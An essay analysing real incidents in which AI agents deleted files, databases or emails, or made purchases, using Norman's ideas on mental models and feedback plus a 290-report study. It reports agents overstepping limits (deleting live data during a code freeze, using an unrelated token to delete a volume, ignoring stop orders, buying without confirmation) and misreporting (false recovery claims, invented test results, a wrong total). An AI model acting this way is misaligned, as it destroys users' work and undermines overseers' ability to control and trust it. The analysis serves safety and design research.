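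Quotation marks would have prevented this. ShellCheck's *SC2088*, a documentation page for a program that finds errors in shell commands, explains that the shell does not expand a tilde inside quotes. The stray directory may also have come from quotation marks, since typing `mkdir -p "~/backup"` creates a folder named "~" inside the current one instead of a backup folder in the home directory.

The command was right only if the tilde referred to the stray directory, but the shell expands it to the home directory. Ignorance seems an unlikely explanation, since any introduction to the shell explains the tilde and coding models routinely use it correctly. The error looks more like the slip in `rm paper *`, but calling it a slip requires knowing the intention, and it is unclear how to establish what a language model intended.

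A supervisor who knew the shell and saw the command before it ran had a fair chance of stopping it. But knowing the agent's purpose could make the error harder to see. Someone who had just noticed a stray item named "~" in a listing might read `rm -rf ~` as the agent meant it, as a command to delete that item, and miss that it would delete the home directory.

The command behind a similar loss a few days later would have been easier to spot as dangerous. Willison (2025) quotes it as `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which names three project folders and then the home directory. But the victim had reportedly turned on auto-approval, according to *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a Hacker News discussion started by tamnd in which some readers doubted the whole story. Claude Code's current check on deleting the home directory is aimed at commands like these, and it protects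 people whether or not they know that `~` means the home directory.

### Junctions into live files

The most recent of the three cases involved links. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported on 25 September 2026 that a developer had lost 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The source was a Reddit post that its author later deleted, so the details may be inaccurate.

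SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a developer who asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well. One task was to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, so its deletion followed the links and removed the live files. It also damaged the project's Git repository, the record of earlier versions, beyond recovery. Readers on Reddit criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

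Here the agent believed that everything under the test folder belonged to the test copy, but some of it was the live project under a second path. A supervisor could have known this, because the ordinary Windows `dir` command labels junctions in its listings and the developer may have created them. But software can create junctions too. In an earlier report in Zhong and colleagues' collection, Claude Code was removing copies of a project that used pnpm, a package installer that creates junctions. The agent followed junctions out of the project and deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

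A supervisor who knows about the links also has to realise that the agent may not, and that the links matter for the task at hand. A Codex user who posted *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* lost about 240 gigabytes after redirecting Downloads, Documents and other folders to a second drive. The user had set up the redirection and so knew about it, though whether it caused the deletion is unclear. A request to delete the test folder doesn't show that a link is involved, because the path it gives is the right one. The program that does the deleting also matters, because some programs remove only the link while others follow it and delete the files it points to.

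Of the three cases, this one best supports the mismatch explanation. A developer who remembered the junctions and knew the agent might follow them would surely have removed them first or done that job by hand. In the other cases, Gupta needed to know about an event that had just happened, and the owner of the "~" directory needed to see a command and read it literally.

### Consistency across tools and runs

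Norman's first principle was that a system should follow one set of rules throughout. Agents inherit the inconsistencies of the systems they run on, and harnesses add more. The same tilde that the shell expanded in one case remained a plain character in Antigravity's permission rules, although the user who complained about it noted that Claude Code does expand it in some of its own. Zhong and colleagues also compared the default rules that six harnesses apply to their built-in file tools:

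| Harness | Changing a file in the project | Using a file outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses |

Someone who moves from Claude Code to Cursor will be wrong to expect a permission prompt before the agent changes a file. The rules in the table also do not cover shell commands, so an agent that cannot read a file with the built-in tool can sometimes read it with `cat`. Designers could fix much of this by agreeing on common rules, as Norman wanted Unix programmers to do.

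The model is harder to understand. Unix commands had odd names, but the same command always did the same thing in the same situation. `cat a b > a` always destroys the original contents of `a`, so a user can learn to avoid it after one accident. Harnesses usually have the model choose its words partly at random, and small differences in the preceding text can also change the result. The same request might therefore lead to a harmless command one day and a destructive one the next.

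A supervisor cannot tell from an average success rate whether an agent's failures are predictable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time might always fail on the same tenth of its tasks, and people can then learn which tasks to keep for themselves, or it might fail any task one time in ten, with no pattern to learn. To find out which, a tester has to run each task several times and count how often all the attempts at it succeed.

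Personal experience is a poor substitute for that test. Suppose an agent handles one kind of clean-up correctly 98% of the time and each run is independent. It has about an 82% chance of getting through ten runs without an error, but only a 36% chance of getting through fifty. A supervisor who has seen twenty runs go well may feel sure of the agent, but still cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

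The incident reports show agents behaving inconsistently within a single session. One user complained that Claude Code kept committing and publishing code without permission, despite written rules and repeated corrections. Another told it not to delete a piece of code, and it immediately tried to delete the code again. These complaints show that agents sometimes don't stick to corrections, but people rarely file a report when a correction works, so we can't use the complaints to estimate how often corrections fail.

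### Describing a system that learned its behaviour

Norman's second principle, that designers should give users an explicit model, is the hardest to apply to agents. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated a version of this problem at two conferences in 1997, and a magazine printed excerpts.

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) had different ideas of what users need. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his name for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in small reversible steps and see each result at once. He thought people should be able to predict what a system would do, because only then could they take responsibility for what they did with it. Maes thought computers had become too complicated, and people too busy, for direct manipulation to be enough. She said that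 even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would still want somebody else to fix it.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the billing suggested. Maes described agents as a complement to direct manipulation and said that users had to understand what an agent did, know its limits and be able to bypass it. Shneiderman said he could have written her last slide. He also accepted that software might adapt itself below the level the user deals with. For example, a computer can scatter a saved file across the disk, so long as the user can always retrieve it.

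Today's agents do not keep to that division. The part that learned its behaviour chooses which files to delete, and the user needs to be able to predict that choice. Maes's side of the debate does not cover these agents either. When someone in the audience asked about medical systems and cockpits, she said she worked on applications where errors did little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that always did the right thing. A bad suggestion for a web page, she said, was "not a big deal". She was right that people would want to delegate, but they have since delegated work well outside the limits she set for her own agents.

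Shneiderman later described how a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, took photographs during one of the debates with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost all of them came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in a small area at the centre of the picture, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining this, and gave part to Wexelblat and part to the manufacturer for inadequate feedback.

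One sentence of instruction would have saved those photographs. No such sentence exists for a language model, because nobody wrote the rules by which it chooses a command. Its makers can test it and describe its tendencies. They can also explain how it works inside, but that would be little help to a supervisor, who could not use the explanation to predict whether the agent will follow a junction. A mental model is useful when it lets a person predict the results of an action, as in the Arizona phaser experiments.

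Many people will fall back on imagining the agent as an assistant. Erickson, in *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, calls this the agent metaphor and observes that it suggests a particular model of what a program is and can do. Many of the expectations it creates are correct, such as that the agent will understand a loosely worded request. But it fails badly for someone in Gupta's position, because a human assistant who had moved the contents of an office would not take the empty room as proof that everything had arrived safely. Norman warned in 1994 that human-like language and faces would encourage expectations of this kind, although he saw no moral objection to using them if there was no deception.

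A designer can do better by describing what the agent cannot do. Maes's group built agents called Kasbah that bought and sold second-hand goods for their users. A user might tell one to sell a CD within two months, ask $12 at first and accept no less than $9. The user could not predict the buyer or the final price, but did not need to, because they already knew the worst sale the agent could make. For a present-day agent, the harness would have to enforce that kind of limit. The harness's programmers can state its rules exactly, so they can provide the explicit model Norman asked for, but they can offer little more than tendencies and warnings about the language model inside it.

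Norman's principle also called for feedback, which the agent needs as much as the person does. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that showed agents which files each command had changed and let them undo the changes. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job. So feedback can correct at least some of an agent's false beliefs, even if nobody can list them beforehand.

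### Written rules as memory aids

Norman's remaining principle was to provide memory aids. Supervisors already write these, though more for the agent than for themselves. They put standing instructions in a text file, named CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, which the harness adds to the model's input.

These rules fail in two ways. Sometimes the model has the rule and does not follow it. One user's file prohibited `git stash drop`, a command that discards changes a programmer has set aside, but Claude Code ran it anyway and destroyed three days of work. When asked about its rules, the agent answered that it focuses on the problem and skips checking them. That answer is also generated text and may have nothing to do with why the agent ran the command.

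In other cases the rule is no longer in the text the model receives. When a session grows too long for the model to process, the harness compacts it, replacing older text with a summary that may omit the rule. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone would not solve this, because it cannot follow an instruction it does not receive. A supervisor who typed the rule two hours ago has no particular reason to suspect that it is gone.

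A supervisor also has to understand that writing more rules doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow them. One subscriber had a 400-line rules file and 24 automatic checks, but still documented five recurring kinds of violation in which the model read the rules, acknowledged them and then broke them.

### Plans shown in advance

According to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, Lemkin had instructed the Replit agent to always show all proposed changes before making them. That should have warned him of what it was about to do, but the agent changed the database without showing him first.

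A plan is useful only if the agent has to wait for an answer before acting. Several harnesses have a planning mode, in which the agent is supposed to read files and propose steps without changing anything. But in some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected up to March 2026, Claude Code shut down running programs or edited a file while in this mode. One user concluded that the model was only instructed to follow the restriction and that the harness did not enforce it.

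When the agent does wait, a plan shows how it has interpreted the request. The teacher who lost years of materials might have seen a step such as "delete files that fit no category" and objected. Plans help less when the agent has false beliefs about its environment. The plan Gupta saw was sound. A plan to remove the stray "~" directory would also have been sound, because the agent erred when it turned that step into a command. "Rebuild the test environment" is a reasonable proposal whether or not the folder contains links to live data.

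A more useful plan would list effects. Langston's `del` command did this for Unix novices by displaying the files it was about to remove. In the junctions case, the developer would have had a chance to spot the live project if the harness had followed every link and listed the full path of each file to be deleted. With 48,000 files, the harness would need to group them by folder for anyone to notice.

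Joint planning goes further by letting the person change the steps, add information or take over part of the work. It resembles Horvitz's proposal, made in response to the arguments over agents, to couple automated services with direct manipulation. He illustrated the idea with Lookout, a system for scheduling meetings. Someone supervising file work can give the agent information as well as receive it. If the agent proposes to delete the test folder, for example, the developer can add that it contains links that must be removed first. This depends on the developer remembering the links at the right moment, though reading the planned step is more likely to remind them than seeing the finished deletion.

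Incident reports cannot show how often plans or joint planning would prevent a loss, because people seldom report a disaster they avoided. Researchers could give supervisors identical tasks with planted errors, let only some supervisors see or edit a plan, and count the files lost and the time spent. The errors should include cases where the agent misinterprets the request and cases where it is wrong about the environment, since reviewing a plan may catch many of the first kind but few of the second. Shneiderman ended the 1997 debate by asking for this sort of evidence, from real users doing real tasks, instead of arguments about whose system was more natural.

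## What caused the recorded losses

Until researchers run the experiments Shneiderman asked for, the main evidence about real losses is accounts written afterwards, some by angry customers and some by the companies they are angry with. Even an honest account can leave out what matters most for Norman's argument, which is what the person believed before anything went wrong. So it helps to decide in advance what would count as a loss caused by a wrong mental model.

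### A test for the mismatch explanation

The mismatch explanation fits a loss if three things are true of the person in charge:

1. They held a false belief about what the files, the agent or the harness would do.
2. While they held it, they had a chance to make a decision that affected the loss.
3. With a true belief, they would have decided otherwise.

A user can lose files without a mistaken belief being the cause. Someone who types `rm paper *` by accident has no false belief. If an agent deletes files without asking and the system has no way to restrict it, the user may be badly mistaken about the agent but has no decision that the mistake could affect. Other users would have taken the risk even if they had understood it.

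The decision can come long before the loss. For example, someone might choose a permission mode or leave a password in a file the agent can read. But it should be a decision about how to do the task, because if the decision to use an agent at all counted, everyone who regretted using one would pass the test.

Surprise is also poor evidence that a person held a false belief, since almost everyone who loses files to an agent is surprised. An agent's failures are often a matter of chance, so a person can know the risk and still sensibly go ahead.

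Suppose auto-approval saves five minutes on every task, and the agent destroys four hours' work once in 500 tasks. Over 500 tasks, the user saves almost 42 hours and loses four. If the agent did the same damage once in 20 tasks, the user would save only 100 minutes for every four hours lost. The same four-hour loss can therefore result from a false belief, if the user thinks the rate is one in 500 when it is really one in 20, or from bad luck, if the user knows the rate is one in 500.

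The hardest thing to establish is what the person would have done if they had not been mistaken. Usually the only evidence is their own account, given after the loss and often as part of a complaint. That account is more credible when the precaution would have been easy, because there is then little reason to think they would have skipped it.

### 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues, whose collection supplied several cases in the previous section, gathered 290 reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They took 205 from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report faults to a program's developers. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of security flaws. The reports covered 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61).

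Of the 290 reports, the researchers classed 158 as incidents (confirmed harm), 49 as exploits (a demonstrated attack) and 83 as weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated harm). They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

They sorted the causes by whether the model, the harness or the user's review had contributed:

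| Cause | Reports (of 290) |
|---|---|
| **Model** | **168** |
| Took an action the user did not intend | 130 |
| Did not follow an instruction | 56 |
| Followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |
| **Harness** | **218** |
| Guardrails failed to stop a harmful action | 147 |
| Fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| **User review** | **105** |
| Auto-approval | 80 |
| Uninformative permission prompt | 31 |

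A report can have several causes, so it may be counted in more than one of the three main totals, which add up to 491. In a typical overlap, the model would have issued the wrong command, the harness would have failed to block it, and the user would have turned off confirmation prompts.

In these reports, agents misjudged the task more often than they ignored or lost an instruction. They pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports and went further than the task required, known as overreach, in 50. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Instructions were ignored or lost in 56 reports, fewer than one in five. In 38 of these the model had the instruction and ignored it, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instruction while compacting a long session (some reports involved both).

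The harness has the largest total, partly because any harmful action that takes place is by definition one the harness failed to stop. Like the unchecked commands of 1981, that failure explains how an error got through, but not why anyone made it.

User review is the only category about the person in charge, and it covers what they approved rather than what they believed. The 31 uninformative prompts come closest to Norman's complaint. In these cases the harness showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains. A person who approves such a command may well have a false belief about the result, even though they had a chance to decide. But the 31 reports are only 11% of the collection, and some users might have approved a clearer prompt without reading it.

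The 80 auto-approval reports are harder to interpret. These users had no chance to stop the particular action, but they had chosen earlier to run without prompts. Zhong and colleagues think such users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. If they are right, these users made an informed trade-off and the mismatch explanation does not apply. But some may have greatly underestimated the risk.

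One Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user may have believed the agent would delete only duplicates, forgotten to switch the protection back on, or knowingly accepted the risk. The settings and the damage would be the same in all three cases.

### Damage, discovery and recovery

For the 207 incidents and exploits, Zhong and colleagues also recorded what happened to the files and how people found out. They left out unknown values, so each percentage below covers only the reports that gave the relevant detail.

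Agents overwrote or otherwise changed data in 44% of the reports, deleted it in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm extended beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or credentials. Confining agents to the project folder could have prevented the harm in at most about 42% of the reports, because in the rest the agents damaged files they were there to work on.

The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports. It gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11%, and recognised the harm and apologised in only 21%. A supervisor who relied on the agent to report the problem would therefore have been told nothing useful or something false in roughly four cases out of five. This strongly supports Norman's point about missing feedback, though it concerns how people learn of a loss more than how the loss begins.

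Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, while 10% noticed later and 8% had not noticed it. Security researchers reported the cases in the last group, which typically involved silent theft of credentials. The true share of unnoticed harm must be higher, because a person who never discovers that a file is gone can't report it.

Recovery was easy in 31% of the reports and took substantial effort in 29%. The remaining 40% were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Better backups would have saved many of the lost files, but they could not have reversed other kinds of harm, such as a leaked password.

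### Limits of the counts

The reports leave out sessions that ended without trouble, so readers cannot use them to calculate a failure rate or rank the products. Claude Code may have the most reports because many of its users post on a public issue tracker, not because it is the most dangerous.

The collection probably undercounts misunderstandings. Seven in ten reports came from GitHub issues, which people file to tell developers about faults in their product. A user who realises they misunderstood what the product would do has less reason to file one and may be embarrassed to.

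Leaving out explicit requests for destructive actions makes this worse. The rule was sensible for a study of agents that misuse their access, since an agent that deletes a folder on request has done its job. But a user might ask an agent to delete the original folder, mistaking it for a spare copy. That false belief would be the direct cause of the request. This is the nearest modern equivalent of `cat a b > a`, and the study's rule could exclude it. The developer with the junctions may have been in a similar position.

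The cause totals also cover all 290 reports, including the 83 with no demonstrated harm, so "auto-approval contributed to 80 reports" doesn't mean that 80 people turned it on and lost their files. Zhong and colleagues were arguing for a new file system, so they naturally sorted causes by what software could detect or block, and had no label for what the user believed.

The counts show that these failures are varied and often coincide, and that written instructions do not reliably prevent them. The counts neither confirm nor refute the mismatch explanation. Testing it requires cases in which the person said what they had expected.

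### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin's loss in July 2025 is well documented because he and Replit both discussed it publicly. According to Fortune, Replit's agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from a live database during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and said this should never have been possible.

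The deletion is not in dispute, but the agent's explanation, that it panicked when its queries returned nothing, may be unrelated to the cause.

Lemkin presumably believed that the freeze would hold. This was a reasonable mistake, since "freeze" sounds like a lock, but it seems to have been only an instruction. He probably had no useful decision to make, because the agent did not ask him before it acted and Replit did not yet separate development databases from live ones automatically. After the incident, Masad announced that separation, better rollback, and a mode for planning without changing anything.

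Lemkin's own view also counts against the mismatch explanation. He told Fortune that all AIs "lie", then added, "Now that I know that better, the same things would have happened." He would have acted differently only afterwards, by challenging the agent when it told him the data was gone for good.

That second belief could have harmed him far more than the first. If he had accepted the agent's false claim and given up, a recoverable deletion would have become a permanent loss, and the case would have easily passed the test.

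The rival explanations account for the deletion better. The agent disobeyed an instruction, and it had access to live data while doing development work. The access is the more useful explanation, because a separate database would have protected the records whether or not the agent obeyed. A missing backup does not explain the loss, since Lemkin got the data back.

### PocketOS and the all-purpose token

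The best evidence for the mismatch explanation comes from Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he describes an incident on a Friday in April 2026, when he was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.

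The agent found that a credential did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. It found an API token, which works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database, and Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

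Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He wrote that he had no idea it could also delete live data, and that he would never have stored it there if he had known. This comes unusually close to meeting the test, because he identifies a specific false belief and a decision he says he would have made differently without it. He was writing after the loss, with a lawyer already involved and two companies to blame, so his account is not neutral. But his claim is easy to believe, because keeping a dangerous token out of a file takes almost no effort.

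Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agreed that Crane's token had the widest access available. He said that a suitable narrower kind existed, but admitted that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. In Norman's terms, the system image led a competent user to the wrong conclusion.

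The two accounts differ on whether Crane had a good alternative. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied with a list that includes tokens for a single workspace, a single project or one environment in a project. These limit where a token works, but the only option he describes as having detailed permissions is for outside applications that act on a user's behalf. A token for the live project might therefore still have been able to delete its database, and Crane's safest choice may have been the one he named, which was not to leave the token lying about.

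Railway was also inconsistent in the way Norman complained about in 1981. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website could undo it within 48 hours, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. A customer who expected the API to work like the website would have been wrong. Railway has since given both the same delay.

Crane was also wrong about the backups, as was everyone else for a while. He first restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway did keep separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Good Morning America reported that Crane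 announced the recovery on the Sunday. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the restoration took about an hour.

The permanent damage was therefore smaller than early coverage suggested, although losing a Saturday did harm the rental firms. A backup existed, but the person who needed it didn't know about it and couldn't reach it, so "no usable backup" is the wrong explanation.

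Crane also blamed the agent for breaking its rules. In its written "confession", the agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule did not strictly cover it, but a sensible employee would have understood that the rule's purpose applied. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Abdelwahab likewise thinks agents can have a wrong model of how staging differs from production. If that happened here, Crane's model of the token and the agent's model of the volume were both wrong, and correcting either might have saved the database.

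### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue connected an agent named OpenClaw to her main email inbox. Fortune (2026) describes her as director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta, so she knew more about the dangers than most users. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she sent it instructions from her phone.

According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the director told the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete and to wait for her instruction before acting, but it began deleting messages anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that her posts included screenshots in which she ordered it to stop. It did not, and she wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb."

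TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete them. All these accounts are based on Yue's own posts. She had little reason to invent a story that made her look careless, but her diagnosis of the cause is still one person's account.

She concluded that the agent had lost her order to wait. It had behaved well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the harness had to compact the session, and the summary left out the order. If she is right, the agent did not disregard the order, at least at first, because it no longer had it. It is less clear why her later orders to stop had no effect.

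Yue wrongly expected her instruction to stay in force when she moved to the larger inbox. She had a clear chance to decide, because she chose to connect that inbox. She did not say what she would have done if she had known the instruction would vanish. But she had told the agent to wait for permission and had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files, so she is unlikely to have gone ahead, and the case probably passes the test.

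Yue explained compaction readily afterwards and may have understood it beforehand, but she did not know that it was happening in this session and had removed the instruction. In that respect her error resembles the mode errors people made in `ed`. A message on her phone that the instruction was gone would have helped her more than further explanation in the manual.

The agent's weeks of good behaviour also misled her because the toy inbox was evidently too small to cause the failure. Even a thousand perfect runs on it would have revealed nothing about what happened when the session grew too long.

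Excessive access is a serious alternative explanation for this loss. An agent needs only read access to suggest deletions. Yue intended the agent to delete mail once she had approved its suggestions, so read-only access would have been inconvenient. But a harness that held every deletion until she approved it would have protected the inbox without relying on the agent's memory.

### A dozen eggs

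The smallest loss was $31.43. In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), Geoffrey Fowler describes testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that used its own web browser. He gave it his address and grocery service logins and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered".

Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, a delivery service. He walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app notified him of a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and the rest of the charge was for delivery, fees and a tip. Operator had not asked permission, and it reported the total as $19.68.

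OpenAI did not dispute this. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and the company said it had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

Fowler wrote that when he handed over his logins, he did not think about the credit cards saved in those accounts. He presumably knew the cards were there, so this sounds more like a lapse than a false belief. It resembles forgetting that a file named "final" already exists before copying over it.

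He may also have assumed that Operator would ask before spending money. That would have been natural, because Operator paused so often for logins and other details that he counted the interruptions among its biggest limitations. It would also have matched what OpenAI intended. If he did assume this, his mental model fit the design but not how the product actually behaved, and studying OpenAI's rules would not have corrected it.

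He could have reduced the risk when he entered his logins and again when he left the room. If he had been warned that confirmations sometimes failed, he would probably have removed the cards or stayed to watch. The mismatch explanation is plausible, but he does not say enough about his expectations to establish it. Operator certainly went beyond a request to search, and the safeguard that should have caught this did not work. Inattention also played some part, but a user who has to watch every click gains little by delegating the shopping.

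### Weighing the rivals

| Case | Instruction or safeguard that failed | Access beyond the task | Recovery | Does the mismatch explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The freeze | Live database | Lemkin restored the data | Not the deletion, by his own account |
| PocketOS | Written rules, according to Crane | All-purpose token | Railway restored the data | Yes, for the token |
| Inbox | The order to wait, which compaction removed | Power to delete mail | Unclear | Probably |
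| Eggs | Confirmation before purchases | Saved credit cards | Fowler paid and received the eggs | Possibly |

All four agents had more access than their tasks required. Narrower access would have prevented every one of these losses, even if nobody's beliefs had been corrected. On this evidence, excess access is the strongest candidate for a common cause.

The mismatch explanation can still be right, because excessive access and a false belief can both contribute to the same loss. Crane's token gave the agent too much access, and the agent could reach the token because Crane did not know what it allowed. In the Replit case, however, the access came from the way the product worked, and Lemkin's beliefs had little to do with it.

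Disregarded instructions explain the losses less completely. In each case an instruction or a promised safeguard failed, but the person had usually relied on it when deciding how much the agent could access. Someone who knew that an instruction might fail could have added a barrier that didn't depend on the agent obeying. Backups affected how bad the losses were, and at PocketOS how long the trouble lasted, but they could not have stopped an agent from deleting anything.

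Four cases are too few to say which pattern is typical, and these four became famous partly because the victims could describe them well. Three of the victims ran or worked at technology companies, and the fourth was a newspaper columnist. Less expert users may have more false beliefs about agents, but they are less likely to write a post explaining which belief was false.

### The Swedish television series

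A fifth story, which spread widely in October 2026, probably does not belong with the others. On 14 October, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a report by the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge*. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources said the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the finished edit. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

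Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed that same day. A day later, Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, though the article also mentioned that TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor". By 19 October, Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) had reported TV4's full finding that a person had deleted the show by mistake, no AI was involved, and a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the season again, and the premiere moved to 2027.

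TV4's investigation was not independent, and the broadcaster has a reputation to protect. Still, a named programme director and a completed investigation are better evidence than anonymous sources on the first day. "Human error" could mean that somebody slipped or that they misunderstood what they were deleting. The only cause TV4 has specified is the failed backup, which would have been just as bad if an AI agent had done the deleting.

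The story is a reason to be cautious about large tallies of agent accidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, so it benefits when the problem looks large. Its cases may be genuine, and an investigator could use them as leads. But some may also be among the 290 reports, so nobody should add the two totals. An investigator would need to ask the same questions about each case as about the Swedish one: whether an agent was involved, who says so, and what the person in charge believed at the time.

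## Feedback when the agent does the work

Norman complained in 1981 that Unix printed too little for novices to tell what had happened. An AI agent, by contrast, proposes a plan, comments on its progress and ends with a summary. Yet in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, most of the agents that did harm carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so a supervisor could have read all their output without learning that files were missing.

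Norman returned to feedback at the end of the 1980s, in work on aircraft cockpits. Piloting an automated plane is more like overseeing an AI agent than using Unix is, because a machine does much of the flying while people watch it.

### Autopilots that hid the problem

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that automatic equipment worked well in normal conditions but gave people too little feedback to cope with abnormal ones. He disagreed with critics at the time, who often blamed industrial accidents on too much automation.

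In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The loss would have swung the plane to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

On another flight, an autopilot hid a fuel leak by correcting for the growing imbalance between the wings. This crew was luckier, because the second officer noticed that the fuel in one tank was falling although he was feeding the engines from another. He didn't know why, but he mentioned it, and the captain sent him to look at the wing. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right.

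Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain is not flying the plane in either case, but a first officer would probably have remarked that he seemed to be correcting more and more, and wondered aloud what was happening.

People can withhold feedback too. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed while landing on Cape Cod after the captain failed to answer a warning that they were too low. The silence did not alarm the first officer, because the captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired him, hardly ever answered. This time the captain could not answer, and may already have died of a heart attack. The first officer had learned to treat silence as normal, much as Unix users did. Since no automation was involved, Norman took the crash as evidence that the underlying problem was missing feedback.

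The weak point in his argument is that the crews had the information. An autopilot moves the same control wheel that the pilots use, so anyone in the cockpit could have seen it turning. Norman acknowledged this, and a footnote describes a simulator replay of the fuel leak that he took part in. The second officer in the simulator didn't notice the wheel turning, even though he had read the accident report. Displayed information is of little use as feedback unless something draws a busy person's attention to it.

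Norman thought designers understandably left out feedback because the machine works without it. But once people have given a command to automatic equipment, they need feedback to update their mental model of the equipment, and they have no other way to do so. He wanted automation that would comment on its own difficulties as a colleague does, without nagging, but he admitted that nobody knew how to build it.

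In a later essay on automated cars, Norman recalled the paper as arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors grow complacent. The paper itself puts much more of the blame on the equipment. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because better displays will help a supervisor who lacks information more than one who has stopped looking.

### Bainbridge and the job of watching

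Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was less hopeful about displays in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to check that the automation is working. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, she wrote, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

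If the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if people must monitor the details, the computer has to work in a way and at a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient.

She had also noticed that automatic control can correct for a fault and so hide it until it is too late. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Gemini CLI did the opposite when it failed to create a folder and went on to move Gupta's files into it. He would have kept his files if a simple script had done the job and stopped at the first error.

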